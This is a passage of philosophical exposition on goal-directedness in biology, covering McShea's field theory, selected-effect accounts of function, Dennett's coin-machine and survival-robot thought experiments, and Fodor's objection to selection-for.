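McShea objects more generally that a governor follows the laws of nature as strictly as a marble does, and he sees no principled way to separate processes that merely follow laws from those that some further mechanism controls. One could instead require negative feedback, with something that works as a detector. Tugby notes that this would exclude the marble. It would probably exclude lineages too, unless differences in survival count as a kind of detection.

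### Field theory

McShea keeps persistence and plasticity, drops Nagel's extra condition, and looks for the physical arrangement that makes such behaviour possible. He calls the result field theory and has developed it with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. It has four parts:

1. A goal-directed entity moves or changes inside a larger physical structure, its field.
2. The field extends over the region where the entity may go. It can therefore direct the entity from many starting points and redirect it after a disturbance.
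3. The field lasts a long time compared with the entity's movements or changes, so the direction it gives stays much the same.
4. The entity needs internal mechanisms to respond, but the information about where the goal lies comes from the field.

A field in this sense may be a force field like gravity, but it may also be a chemical gradient, sunlight, or a row of markers that guides ships into a harbour. A collision between two billiard balls does not involve a field, because the balls act on each other only where they touch. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, also contrast a bacterium with a thrown ball, which does not return to its former path if a gust of wind blows it aside.

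Field theory and cybernetics, the study of control that grew out of the 1943 essay, agree about how a homing torpedo works. Cybernetics emphasises the loop of sensor, controller and rudder inside the torpedo, while McShea emphasises the sound spreading through the water, without which the loop would have nothing to respond to. He also thinks this removes the puzzle about future causes, because the torpedo responds to sound that is already there.

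McShea's comparison of a bacterium with a sea turtle shows how much guidance the surrounding field must provide. The bacterium moves on average toward higher concentrations of food, wherever it enters the gradient. The turtle returns to breed on the beach where it hatched, often from hundreds of miles away, and corrects its course when a current drags it aside. It apparently learns the local pattern of the earth's magnetic field as a hatchling and uses the field to find its way back. McShea says the magnetic field indicates both the turtle's position and the direction of its beach.

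The magnetic field can supply a turtle's position, but not, by itself, the direction of its beach. Two turtles from different beaches may meet at the same spot in the ocean, in the same field, and swim off in different directions because they learned different things as hatchlings. McShea accepts that the effect of a field depends on the entity. A neon sign draws hungry drivers to a restaurant and moths to the sign itself, while coyotes stay away. But if the field is the same for both turtles, something inside them must help determine which beach is the goal, and a learned record of a place looks rather like a representation. The bacterium is an easier case because the food gradient itself leads to the food.

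A dung beetle is more like the turtle. McShea and Babcock describe how it rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal the ball, using the Milky Way to stay on course. The Milky Way gives the beetle a fixed reference but contains no information about the dung.

McShea and Babcock also apply the theory to embryos, even though genes might seem to direct development there. They argue that a cell's genes contain no information about where the cell is in the embryo. In a young fruit fly, molecules that the cells secrete form gradients across the whole embryo, and these determine where the head and limbs will grow. The gradients are inside the embryo but outside the parts they direct, so McShea counts them as fields.

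McShea compares his theory with one that Heylighen proposed in 2022, in which goal-directedness is movement toward an attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from a range of surrounding states. In the tube, position 10 is an attractor for starts from 4 to 10. Heylighen describes the mathematical space in which the movement happens, while McShea wants to know what physically causes it. Heylighen also requires anything with a goal to have some autonomy or agency, which McShea does not. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor, so without this requirement a marble rolling toward it would have a goal under Heylighen's theory. A lineage would also need some autonomy or agency to have a goal under that theory.

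### The rails of Aldabra

To apply field theory to evolution, McShea needs an entity and a field. He takes the lineage as the entity, drawing on Hull's argument that species are individuals and on fossil researchers of the 1970s who modelled species as identical particles that could only split or go extinct. McShea's lineages can also respond to their surroundings. He loosely extends the idea to larger groups, such as families of related species, if their members are similar enough to change together.

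The field is the lineage's ecology, meaning the living and non-living conditions that affect which traits do well. On Aldabra these conditions covered the whole island, a larger area than the rails' habitats. They also lasted long enough for the birds to lose flight, since the island stayed free of predators during that time. Other conditions, such as the density of the foliage, could vary without affecting the loss of flight. A rail could feed and nest on the ground because there were no predators, and one that flew may have risked being blown out to sea.

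Rails from Madagascar reached the island at two different times and lost flight both times, which McShea sees as plasticity. He also sees persistence, because random variation must often have threatened to take the lineage in another direction.

The evidence for plasticity is real but limited, since both lineages came from the same ancestral species and arrived on the same island. It would be stronger if very different birds had lost flight there. Biologists know many cases of convergence, the broader pattern in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, and McShea counts these as plasticity too. His evidence for persistence is weaker. He infers from how selection normally works that the rails drifted off course and returned, but nobody observed this. A population in which selection had repeatedly reversed chance changes would be a better test.

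McShea applies the same description at very different scales. A pond may direct a species of fish for a hundred generations. For more than 500 million years, the rise of atmospheric oxygen, which began about 2.5 billion years ago, directed most lineages of microbes toward tolerating oxygen.

McShea grants that he has only redescribed natural selection. So his theory gives biologists no new cause of flightlessness. He says the redescription is meant to show a structure that selection shares with other goal-directed systems. The theory's value depends on whether that structure is important enough to justify calling all these systems goal-directed.

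### Which trends would count

A long-term trend can have several kinds of cause, and McShea counts only some of them as sources of goal-directedness. The simplest case he accepts is a trend that selection drives throughout, as when larger animals in a group do better than smaller ones across the whole range of sizes.

McShea also counts some trends as goal-directed when selection acts only at a boundary. If the first birds were about as small as a bird can be, later species could be larger but not much smaller. The average size would then rise as the group diversified, even if most species were as likely to shrink as to grow. McShea compares the lower limit to the skin of a balloon. A helium atom inside moves freely, but if someone carries the balloon north, the skin takes the atom along. If selection sets the lower limit, because extremely small birds die or fail to breed, he counts the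 trend as goal-directed.

On this view, a trend away from a purely mathematical boundary is not goal-directed, because no physical structure directs it. An animal cannot have fewer than zero limbs, for example, and an organism cannot have fewer than one type of cell. A group that starts near such a minimum may drift upward simply because it cannot go lower.

It takes care to tell the two kinds of boundary apart. Sometimes a useless part arises by chance, and other parts come to depend on it until the organism cannot do without it. McShea compares this to a boss's nephew who is hired without being needed and gradually becomes indispensable. Selection is at work in the growing number of parts, even if the growth may look like the result of logic alone, because organisms that lose such a part die or breed less. McShea therefore counts the trend as goal-directed.

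Selection is not essential to goal-directedness either. When the virus that causes COVID-19 mutates, chemical biases make U, one of the four building blocks of its RNA, replace others more often than chance would predict. The share of U rises until selection opposes any further increase. McShea argues that the bias would push the share back up if something lowered it, so he treats this trend as goal-directed, with the chemistry as its field.

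McShea excludes trends due to chance. A fair coin may come up heads eight times in ten and produce a short trend. Body size may rise for a series of unrelated reasons, such as more food at one time and a colder climate at another. It may fall and recover, which looks like persistence, but no single field guides the changes. McShea admits that chance is hard to rule out in practice. For example, the number of species on Earth has recovered quickly after mass extinctions, but he does not say how many recoveries, or how fast, would show that the trend is persistent.

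These exclusions depart somewhat from the idea that goals are patterns of behaviour. Two groups could show the same rise and recoveries, one because of a selective boundary and the other because of a mathematical one, and only one of them would have a goal. For McShea, then, the pattern is evidence of a goal, but the physical cause determines whether there is one.

McShea's conclusion about the history of life is also conditional. He claims that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, including trends in complexity and in the fitness of organisms, would be goal-directed if they occurred. Biologists have documented only a few, such as those in body size and in the number of levels of organisation, from single cells to colonies. He does not think that any of the proposed trends was inevitable. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that the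 possibility of failure is part of what makes a process goal-directed. Most acorns, for example, end up as food for squirrels, and lions usually fail to catch the gazelles they chase.

### Too many goals

Okasha thinks that attempts to define goals by how a system behaves have failed to exclude the marble, to identify a single goal for each process, and to explain how a process can have a goal that it never reaches or that does not exist.

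McShea accepts that the marble has a goal, though only in a very simple way. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Nagel worried that counting such cases would mean nearly every process had a goal, which would make the word useless. But a property that nearly everything has, such as temperature, can still be useful if things have it to different degrees.

Finding the right scale is difficult, because the marble scores higher than the bacterium if we measure only plasticity and persistence. McShea suggests that a full measure might also include the complexity of the field and how specific a target the entity can follow. An ecology can act on an animal's teeth, metabolism and coat at once, whereas gravity only changes the marble's position, so counting complexity would put lineages well above marbles. But McShea is unsure which way specificity should count, since pursuing a general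 goal may be harder than pursuing a narrow one. Until someone settles these questions, we can't use the scale to say much about whether a lineage is more goal-directed than a bacterium.

Bedau raises a further problem with malfunctioning systems. Suppose a faulty thermostat reliably brings a room to 50 degrees when its owner has set it to 68. It is persistent and plastic with respect to 50, so its goal is 50 on a purely behavioural account. Someone who thinks machines have goals independently of their makers could accept this result. The same result is harder to accept for a diseased animal that reliably maintains a dangerous temperature.

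The measure of plasticity also shows why behaviour doesn't identify a single goal. In the tube, we took positions 9 and 10 as the goal region, but the bacterium also scores 0.7 if the region is position 10 alone, or everything from 4 to 10. Enlarging the region never lowers the score, which reaches 1.0 when the region is the whole tube. We could look for the smallest region that the bacterium reliably reaches, which would be position 10. But if position 10 is also the warmest place in the tube, we can't tell from the score whether the goal is food or warmth.

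An experimenter could separate food from warmth by moving one of them. McShea could add that only the food gradient directs the bacterium. This helps when we know what the entity responds to. We can say that Aldabra's ecology favoured rails that did not fly, but it also favoured rails that spent less energy on wings. McShea accepts that evolutionary goals may be unspecific. A trend toward intelligence, he says, need not favour human intelligence over that of an octopus, just as wanting to eat does not determine what a person will eat.

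### Goals that a system never reaches

Missing goals, such as the mouse in Scheffler's example of a cat at an empty mousehole, are especially difficult for a theory based on feedback. Tugby points out that if negative feedback means receiving signals from the target, a system cannot get feedback from a target that does not exist. He also mentions scientists searching for a chemical element that does not exist, who cannot reach it by any route, let alone by several.

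The obvious repair is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances, as Sommerhoff already did in defining his terms and Nagel sometimes did. The cat that would forget the mouse for salmon is a problem for this repair. We can't solve it by adding that the cat would catch a mouse if its goal did not change, because that uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is.

Tugby then asks what makes such statements true. It seems natural to say that the cat would chase a mouse because it wants to catch one. If so, its goal explains what it would do, so what it would do cannot also explain its goal. An opponent could answer that the cat's nerves and muscles explain what it would do, without mentioning goals. That answer may be right, but it does not identify which of the many things the cat would do is its goal.

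Some defenders of the feedback account have added an inner representation. They propose that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the temperature it is set to reach, even if the room never gets there. But this gives up the idea that behaviour alone is enough. Tugby prefers to treat directedness as a real property, which he calls a power, like that of the live wire. He suggests that a goal-directed power is one that a system could exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. He admits that this may not cover impossible goals, because it is unclear how anything could have a power to do the impossible.

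Field theory accounts for some missing goals more easily. If the sea has washed away the beach where a turtle hatched, the turtle can still use the magnetic field to swim to where the beach used to be. Similarly, under field theory, a rail lineage that drowns before it has fully lost flight was directed toward flightlessness as long as the island's ecology favoured it. A view based only on past successes could not support this conclusion about the first rails to settle on the island.

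The scientists searching for an element that does not exist are a harder case, because no field outside them leads to it. McShea and Babcock suggest that human goals involve fields within the nervous system, but if a pattern of brain activity directs the search for something that isn't there, it is hard to see how it differs from a representation. Field theory may therefore need, for animals with minds, the inner states it was meant to do without. Lineages do not obviously have this problem, since nobody needs to suppose that they pursue anything impossible.

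### A definition or a discovery

McShea replies to counterexamples in general by saying that his claim is empirical, and that he is not defining goals or treating persistence and plasticity as necessary and sufficient for having one. He says that all the goal-directed systems we know consist of an entity inside a field, and that other arrangements are possible but impractical. For example, one could build a car that follows a fixed list of turns with no outside guidance, but the slightest error would put it off the road.

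An empirical claim of this kind needs a way to identify goal-directed systems before we look for their fields. McShea uses persistence and plasticity as signs. When a marble shows both, he concludes that it is slightly goal-directed, so it cannot count against him. Something that corrects its course without an external field could, and a missile with inertial guidance is a possible example. It measures its own accelerations and corrects its path without signals from the target or the landscape. McShea could reply that small errors build up, which limits how well the missile can do this. Still, it recovers from disturbances that would throw the car with its list of turns off course.

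Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is a single phenomenon. Explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog tells us nothing about how a salamander regrows a limb or a salmon finds its stream. McShea would say that these processes share a structure at a more general level. To settle the matter, biologists would have to find that the shared structure predicts something. For example, if lineages recovered from disturbances more reliably when their ecological fields were larger or more stable, that would be a reason to group them with bacteria and turtles. McShea says that his theory makes such comparisons possible, and he and a colleague proposed measures of persistence and plasticity in 2020. Most of this work has yet to be done for evolutionary trends.

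### Intention

McShea denies that any intention has guided the history of life, but he thinks that wanting and intending are probably further cases of an entity inside a field. McShea and Babcock give the example of someone who means to clear pine cones from a yard. He stops for a snack, answers a text message and would prefer to do something else, but eventually goes outside. His intention persists through the interruptions, much as a bacterium keeps moving toward food despite being knocked about.

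McShea gives two answers to the question of why evolution does not have intentions if the two share a structure. One is that the structure comes in degrees, and a mammal's brain may be so much more complex than an evolutionary trend that it deserves a separate name. The other is that nobody understands intention well enough to say what sets it apart. He sees no barrier in principle to finding a primitive form of intention in a bacterium, or even in a large-scale trend, once it is better understood. He adds that field theory does not support the idea that evolution has anything like an animal's intentions.

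## The case that natural selection gives things purposes nobody understands

A heart stopped by disease still has the purpose of pumping blood. We cannot tell this from its behavior, since it does nothing, and no field around it is steering it back toward pumping. Many philosophers of biology hold that hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which kept animals alive to leave offspring with hearts of their own. On this view, the purpose is real even though nobody ever had it in mind.

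Biologists reached this idea before philosophers did. Garson's *Function and Teleology* cites the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that after Darwin every reflex must have a purpose, but that this is no evidence of choice or will. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, wrote in 1963 that cats have sharp, curved claws to catch mice with. He meant only that natural selection produced such claws because catching mice helped cats survive.

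### Wright's formula

Larry Wright, the philosopher who used plankton to separate goals from functions, gave the idea a general form in 1973. The function of X is Z, he proposed, if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood is a consequence of having a heart, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. A thumping noise is also a consequence of having a heart, but animals don't have hearts because of the noise, so it fails the first condition. The formula fits artefacts too, since manufacturers put windscreen wipers on cars because wipers clear water.

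The difficult word in Wright's analysis is "because". A heart's pumping cannot explain why that same heart exists, since the heart had to exist before it could pump. The obvious solution is to cite the pumping of earlier hearts, but Wright refused to reduce his "because" to a statement about the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that Wright never explained how a truth about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, regards much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea, but adds that several of its writers reject this description. Millikan does, since she denies any overlap between her analysis and Wright's.

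### The leaking hose

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical. Any scientist who tries to seal it passes out. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out is a consequence of its being there, so it meets both of Wright's conditions. Yet nobody thinks the leak is for knocking people out. Boorse made the same point about obesity, which can persist by keeping a person inactive.

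The usual solution is to require natural selection. Hearts that pumped well outcompeted hearts that pumped badly, whereas the leak never competed with other leaks or left copies of itself. With this requirement added, the function of a trait is its selected effect, though Boorse himself considered this solution and rejected it.

The demand for natural selection may exclude too much. Garson takes an example from the biologist Gabriel Dover, in which every member of a small population comes by chance to carry the same variant of a gene, which gives them no advantage. The environment then changes so that nobody could survive without it. The variant now persists because of what it does, but selection had no alternative to favour it over. A strict selected-effect account therefore gives the variant no function. A looser account gives it one, because it requires only that the variant's effect helped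 its bearers survive and reproduce, and so helped the variant persist. The looser account still excludes the hose, because leaks don't reproduce. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, also thinks the demand for natural selection is too strict.

Old selection raises a different problem. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary cyst in place of an eye. Selection once favoured the organ for sight, but the cyst no longer has that function, so it is not a faulty eye. Many defenders of the account therefore consider only recent selection. To decide what counts as recent, the philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed using a period long enough that we would expect a useless part to have shrunk, given the mutation rate and the size of the population.

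### How a thing can fail at what it is for

Millikan roughly describes two ways a thing can get a function. It may be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist because they performed it. Alternatively, a device that already has the function may produce the thing as its normal means of performing that function. The second way covers a can opener of an entirely new design, which is not a copy of anything. The inventor's intention produced it, and Millikan argues that intentions have functions of their own.

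Neither way requires the thing to work. A can opener may never open a can, however hard we force it, and still be a can opener. Most things of a kind may even fail to perform their function. Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although most never do. A definition based on what things usually do gets such cases wrong. Wright's definition of goals has this problem. He held that an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if the behaviour tends to bring about the outcome and occurs because of that tendency. Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. If history determines function, earlier sperm need only have fertilised eggs often enough for the trait to spread.

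The same reasoning applies to behaviour as well as organs. We call an animal's movements "stalking" or "fleeing" because of what they are for, whether or not they succeed. Evolutionary history can therefore help identify the goal of the cat at the empty mousehole. It may not be enough by itself, since the benefit that selection favoured can lie beyond the goal, as it does with the plankton.

William Harvey said in 1628 that the heart's function is to circulate the blood. Critics of the selected-effect account conclude that Harvey cannot have meant anything about selection, since Darwin published his theory more than two centuries later. Karen Neander, who developed the account alongside Millikan, answered that it analyses what modern biologists mean by "function". But Garson points out that many modern biologists use the word for a trait's present survival value and treat the trait's evolution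 as a separate question. Millikan's answer is better because it does not depend on how people use the word. She compares her definition to the discovery that water is H2O, since people could recognise water and talk about it long before they knew what it was.

The account has an odd consequence, which Millikan accepts. Suppose that scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you. Its heart would not be for pumping blood, and when it scratched an itch, the scratching would have no purpose, because nothing about the double has the right history. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, and adds that nothing nearly so complex has ever arisen without a history of selection. The consequence is easier to accept for the heart than for the scratching. If the double reached for a glass of water, most people would say that it was trying to drink. Anyone who insists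 on this will conclude that history explains functions but goals depend at least partly on how a system works now.

### A coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, extended the argument from hearts to thoughts in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, an essay he first circulated as a draft in 1986. His opponents, including John Searle and Fred Dretske, held that human thoughts have their meaning "originally", while books and machines have only the meaning people give them.

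He begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, a device inside enters a certain physical state. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, which counts as a mistake only because the owners and designers wanted a device that detects quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard machine cannot tell them apart. The quarter-balboas that counted as slugs in the United States are now the correct coins, and US quarters are the slugs, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

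Dennett asks when the machine becomes a balboa detector. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it for its ability to detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance doesn't count as one, and it becomes a balboa detector only once somebody notices its usefulness and starts using it. Where the machine's history leaves its purpose unclear, Dennett thinks no hidden fact would settle the question.

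Searle and Dretske could accept all this about a drinks machine, but Dennett claims that it also applies to living things, with natural selection in place of the franchise-holder. The panda's "thumb", for example, is a wrist bone that selection adapted for a new use.

### The survival robot

A second thought experiment is meant to show that people are in the same position as the machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until the year 2401. Something must protect the capsule and supply it with energy for four centuries. You could build an installation in a good location, fixed in place like a plant, but it could not move if someone decided to build a road there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

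You will be asleep, so the robot has to run itself. It must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it must also compete or ally with their robots. It will set smaller goals on the way to its main one, and some of these may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

Dennett's argument then runs as follows:

1. If artefacts have only the purposes they derive from their makers, the robot has only derived purposes, however clever it is.
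2. Natural selection built people, as Richard Dawkins put it, as "survival machines" for their genes.
3. So people stand to selection as the robot stands to its designer.
4. So human purposes are derived too.

Dretske rejected the first step. He thought an artefact could acquire meanings of its own by learning from its surroundings, but could not have them when it was created. Dennett answered that any line between the learning period and what comes after would be arbitrary. He added that if trial and error in one lifetime can give an inner state a meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. The second answer is more persuasive, because Dretske needed a reason why the timescale should matter.

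The third step is more doubtful. The robot's designer wanted to reach 2401 and built the robot for that reason, whereas genes want nothing and selection had no plan. Dennett admits this difference, and calls genes as stupid as anything could be, but it changes the sense in which a purpose is "derived". The drinks machine gets its purpose from people who already have one. On Dennett's own account, living things get theirs from a process that represents nothing. He shows that natural selection is a cause of human purposes, but it does not follow that they come from something that already had a purpose, as the drinks machine's does.

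The cause of a purpose also does not determine its content. Dennett notes that people can learn to ignore the preservation of their genes, even though they would not exist without it. *Response to Buller* quotes a 1988 passage in which the evolutionary psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson write that no one imagines "that genetic posterity (fitness) is a superordinate 'goal'" in any direct sense. Selection can explain why people love their children even if no one wants to spread genes.

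### Reasons that nobody had

A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, because the eggs would hatch into competitors for food, but the chick surely doesn't know that. Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why the behaviour exists, although neither the animal nor anything else has ever represented it.

The rationale "floats" only in the sense that nobody has it in mind. Cuckoos that pushed out eggs got more food and left more young than cuckoos that did not, so the behaviour spread. A biologist who works this out discovers a reason that existed before there were biologists. Animals can vary in how far they understand the rationale themselves. A human who murders a rival heir may know exactly why he does it, and Dennett allows for many cases between the cuckoo and the murderer.

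In later work Dennett called this pattern "competence without comprehension". He found it in computers as well as in evolution, since a machine can add correctly without knowing what a number is. His essay gives a much smaller-scale example, the enzymes that select amino acids before a cell builds a protein. They make only about one error in 3,000, because further steps remove wrong choices. The enzymes have no notion of an error, but these steps exist because they removed errors, and cells that removed errors did better.

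Competence of this kind is enough for functions, since an enzyme can have the function of correcting errors without understanding them. Whether it is enough for a goal depends on what a goal requires. If a goal requires only a representation of the outcome, the cuckoo chick might have the goal of clearing the nest without understanding the free-floating rationale, which is that clearing it reduces competition for food. An experimenter would still have to find out whether the chick represents an empty nest or just pushes whatever touches its back.

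### Whether selection shares the purposes of its products

People often confuse the claim that products of selection, such as hearts and cuckoos, have purposes with the claim that selection itself has goals. Daly (1991) accepts the first claim and denies the second in the title *Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do*. These positions are consistent, just as a drought can make animals thirsty without being thirsty itself.

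The selected-effect account gives little support to the idea that selection has goals. Hearts have a function because they are copies of earlier hearts that spread by pumping blood, but the process of selection is not a copy of earlier processes that spread by producing hearts. Most lineages also lack this kind of history. If selection shrank the wings of the Aldabra rails because small wings saved energy, then saving energy may be a selected effect of small wings. But the lineage's loss of flight did not come about because earlier lineages had lost flight and left more descendant lineages. If lineages compete and some split more often than others, such a history is possible in principle, and a tendency of the whole lineage might then have a function, but the rails provide no evidence of such a history.

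Dennett's language makes his position harder to determine. He writes of "what Mother Nature had in mind" and of reasons that selection "recognized". He says that if anything has original intentionality, the kind that derives from no other source, natural selection does. He also calls its intentionality just as real as ours. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that selection has goals and that we inherit them.

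But in the same essay he insists that selection has no foresight, purpose or representations, and he explains the metaphor. Bad designs arise as well as good ones, and we see only those that lasted. To say that "Mother Nature" chose hearts for pumping is to say that hearts spread because they pumped. This gives a cause, but it doesn't identify a goal that selection would have failed to reach if hearts had never evolved.

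Dennett can therefore avoid attributing goals to selection, but he cannot easily do so while keeping the parallel with the coin machine's owner, who did have a purpose to pass on. His view of the mind also makes it harder for him than for Daly to draw a sharp line. He counts something as having beliefs and desires when treating it that way reliably predicts what it does, an approach he calls the intentional stance.

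### Fodor's objection

The account depends on the idea that selection favours a trait for one of its effects and not for others. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that selection cannot do this. He starts with frogs, which snap at flies. Frogs that eat flies leave more offspring, so we could say that selection favoured the snapping for catching flies. But frogs also snap at small lead pellets, and we could equally say that selection favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things, most of which happened to be flies.

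His objection has these steps:

1. Where frogs evolved, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things went together.
2. When two traits always go together, individuals with one have the other, so selection makes both more common to the same degree.
3. Yet to say that selection favoured one and not the other is to treat them differently.
4. A mind could make such a difference, as when a breeder cares about only one of the traits. So could a law of nature about which trait produces success.
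5. Selection has no mind. Nor are there laws about which traits succeed, because a trait that helps in one setting does harm in another.
6. So there is no fact about which of the two traits selection favoured.

If this is right, selection could not have favoured hearts for pumping either, because a heart's pumping and its noise also go together. There would then be no selected effects, and no reasons of the kind Dennett describes.

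### Counterfactuals and experiments

One reply is that the two traits would have had different effects if they had occurred separately. Animals with silent hearts that pumped would have done well, while animals with noisy hearts that did not pump would have died. Fodor answers that selection acts only on what actually happens, and that only a mind can take account of silent hearts that never existed.

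Natural selection does not have to take account of hypothetical cases. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a children's toy that shows why. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy sorts out the green balls, but it does so because they are small. A small red ball would also fall through because of the size of the holes, whether or not anyone ever makes one.

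Experiments can bring out the same kind of fact in living things. Imagine a species of mouse in which one gene makes the coat both dark and thick. Mice with the gene survive the winter more often, but this doesn't show whether the colour or the warmth is responsible. So an experimenter clips some of the dark mice and bleaches some of the thick-coated ones, and then releases 100 of each kind:

| Coat | Survivors out of 100 |
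|---|---|
| Dark and thick | 60 |
| Pale and thin | 30 |
| Dark and thin, after clipping | 60 |
| Pale and thick, after bleaching | 30 |

Changing the colour of the mice's coats affects their survival, but changing the thickness does not. In these conditions selection favours the gene for the dark coat, and the thick coat comes along with it. This might be because owls have trouble seeing dark mice on dark ground. That explanation depends only on how light and owls' eyes work in that place, so it needs no general law about dark coats, and on snow the result might be the reverse. The fourth step of Fodor's argument leaves out the possibility that a particular causal process can make the difference without a mind or a law about which traits succeed.

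Biologists can't experiment on a population that died out long ago, so many claims about why a trait evolved are guesses. This doesn't show that there are no facts about past selection.

The frog is a harder case than the mice because both of the fly's traits affect the frog's survival. Frogs would starve if we replaced the flies with equally nourishing food that was too pale for them to notice, and they would also starve if we replaced the flies with lead pellets. The frog catches the fly because it looks like a small, dark, moving thing, and benefits from the catch because the fly is food. Both traits are links in the causal chain from the frog's eye to its offspring. We can use an experiment to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, such as the heart's pumping from its noise, but not to determine which link in a chain the behaviour is for.

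Dennett accepts this. He discusses a detector, found in animals from fish to people, that responds to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such a pattern usually means another animal is facing you. The detector might be for noticing symmetry, noticing that something is looking at you, or noticing predators. Dennett thinks each description is useful and that no further fact makes any one of them the correct one.

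Fodor thought an account of thought could not be this vague, and he had a point about human thought. Someone may want to meet the new mayor but not an old rival, unaware that they are the same man. Ancestors' success at meeting people could not determine that the goal is to meet the mayor rather than the rival. Millikan would reply that selection built the capacity to form such intentions, and that each new intention derives its function from that capacity. The reply is plausible, but it relies on the person's brain to produce a state that represents the man as the mayor and not as the rival.

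## The case that genetic information is a rudimentary understanding

Ostriches hatch with calluses in two places where their skin will later rub against the ground. Calluses normally form in response to friction, but an embryo cannot detect where the friction will be. Its genes apparently make calluses grow in the right places without any rubbing. If those genes carry information about the bird's future surroundings, and if carrying such information is a very simple kind of understanding, then someone can hold that goals require understanding and still allow that a mindless embryo has goals.

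The argument has four steps:

1. A system can have a goal only if it has some grasp of the outcome.
2. Grasping an outcome takes no more than an inner state that represents the outcome, can be wrong or go unsatisfied, and steers what the system does.
3. Inherited DNA is an inner state of this kind.
4. So organisms, and perhaps lineages, can meet the condition for having goals without having minds.

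Even if every step is right, the argument only answers an objection to the claim that evolution has goals. A system could understand an outcome without having it as a goal, as a rat can expect a shock without aiming at one.

Okasha gives conditional support to the first two steps. He thinks goal-directedness is a real feature of the world only if goal-directed processes share something in their inner workings. Otherwise, the processes we call goal-directed may have little in common except that they seem purposeful to us. The best candidate for the shared feature, in his view, is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the process. A conscious intention is one such state, so this account explains why human action belongs in the same class as a salmon's homing. Okasha adds that the account can cover embryo growth only if states of the genome represent outcomes, which is more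 controversial than saying that brain states do.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* describes a field in which some writers consider talk of information a crucial advance and others consider almost every biological use of it a serious error. Even writers who defend the third step tend to avoid the word "understanding".

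### Mayr's genetic program

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. He thought a program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. On this view, a fertilised egg's DNA already contains the egg's goal, so the goal does not lie in the future.

Mayr distinguished programmed processes from those that merely come to an end, such as the cooling of a hot piece of iron. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone released from the hand reaches the ground predictably, so by his standard it is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that if a falling stone killed someone in the mountains, Engels would have to say it was programmed to kill. This is a poor reply, since Engels could say the stone was programmed only to fall. Mayr's better argument was that every lump of uranium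 decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique, which is why one egg becomes a turkey and another a goose.

Some programs leave room for experience. A newly hatched gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent, but learns what to treat as its parent from what it sees early in life. Mayr called this an open program and contrasted it with the closed programs he thought control most insect behaviour. He also described programs outside the DNA. When a male turkey displays to a hen, its nervous system controls the movements, although genes guided that system's growth.

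Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure, and pointed out that the knee jerk is programmed but seems to have no goal. Mayr answered that some reflexes clearly serve an end, such as the blink that protects the eye, and that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant by-product of how certain nerves work. That is reasonable, but it means an inherited mechanism for producing a movement is not enough for a goal. Mayr once counted even loaded dice as programmed because someone has fixed them to give a wanted result, although the weight in a die makes a six more likely without representing a six. He later treated artefacts as mere analogies.

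Okasha doubts that the genome is a program because the activity of genes depends too much on their surroundings. His doubt applies to open programs as well. Even an open program is supposed to start the process it controls, but outside triggers often determine whether a gene is active. He concludes that Mayr gave genes priority over environmental causes without good reason.

Someone who defends the third step can give up the idea of a genetic program. DNA might represent an outcome even if much else determines when and how it takes effect, just as a written order can represent a meal even though a cook has to make it. But without the idea of a program, we need another reason to think that DNA represents anything.

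### Information that selection put in DNA

A dark cloud carries information about rain because dark clouds and rain tend to go together. A weather forecast also carries information about rain, but Maynard Smith (2000) argued in *The Concept of Information in Biology* that the two differ in an important way. The forecast has the form it does because it conveys that information, whereas predicting rain is not what makes the cloud dark. He thought DNA resembles the forecast, since a gene has its particular sequence because of what that sequence did for earlier organisms. A forecast needs a writer, and for DNA he gave that role to natural selection.

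Maynard Smith supported this with a board game, Fox and Geese, in which four geese try to corner a fox. In his example, one engineer writes a string of 0s and 1s that determines how much weight the geese give to rules such as staying in line. Most people would agree that this string contains instructions. A second engineer starts with random strings, tests each one against a good fox player, copies the most successful ones with random changes, and repeats the process until the geese always win. Maynard Smith argued that the resulting string contains instructions too, because nobody could tell from the strings and the moves which engineer had produced which.

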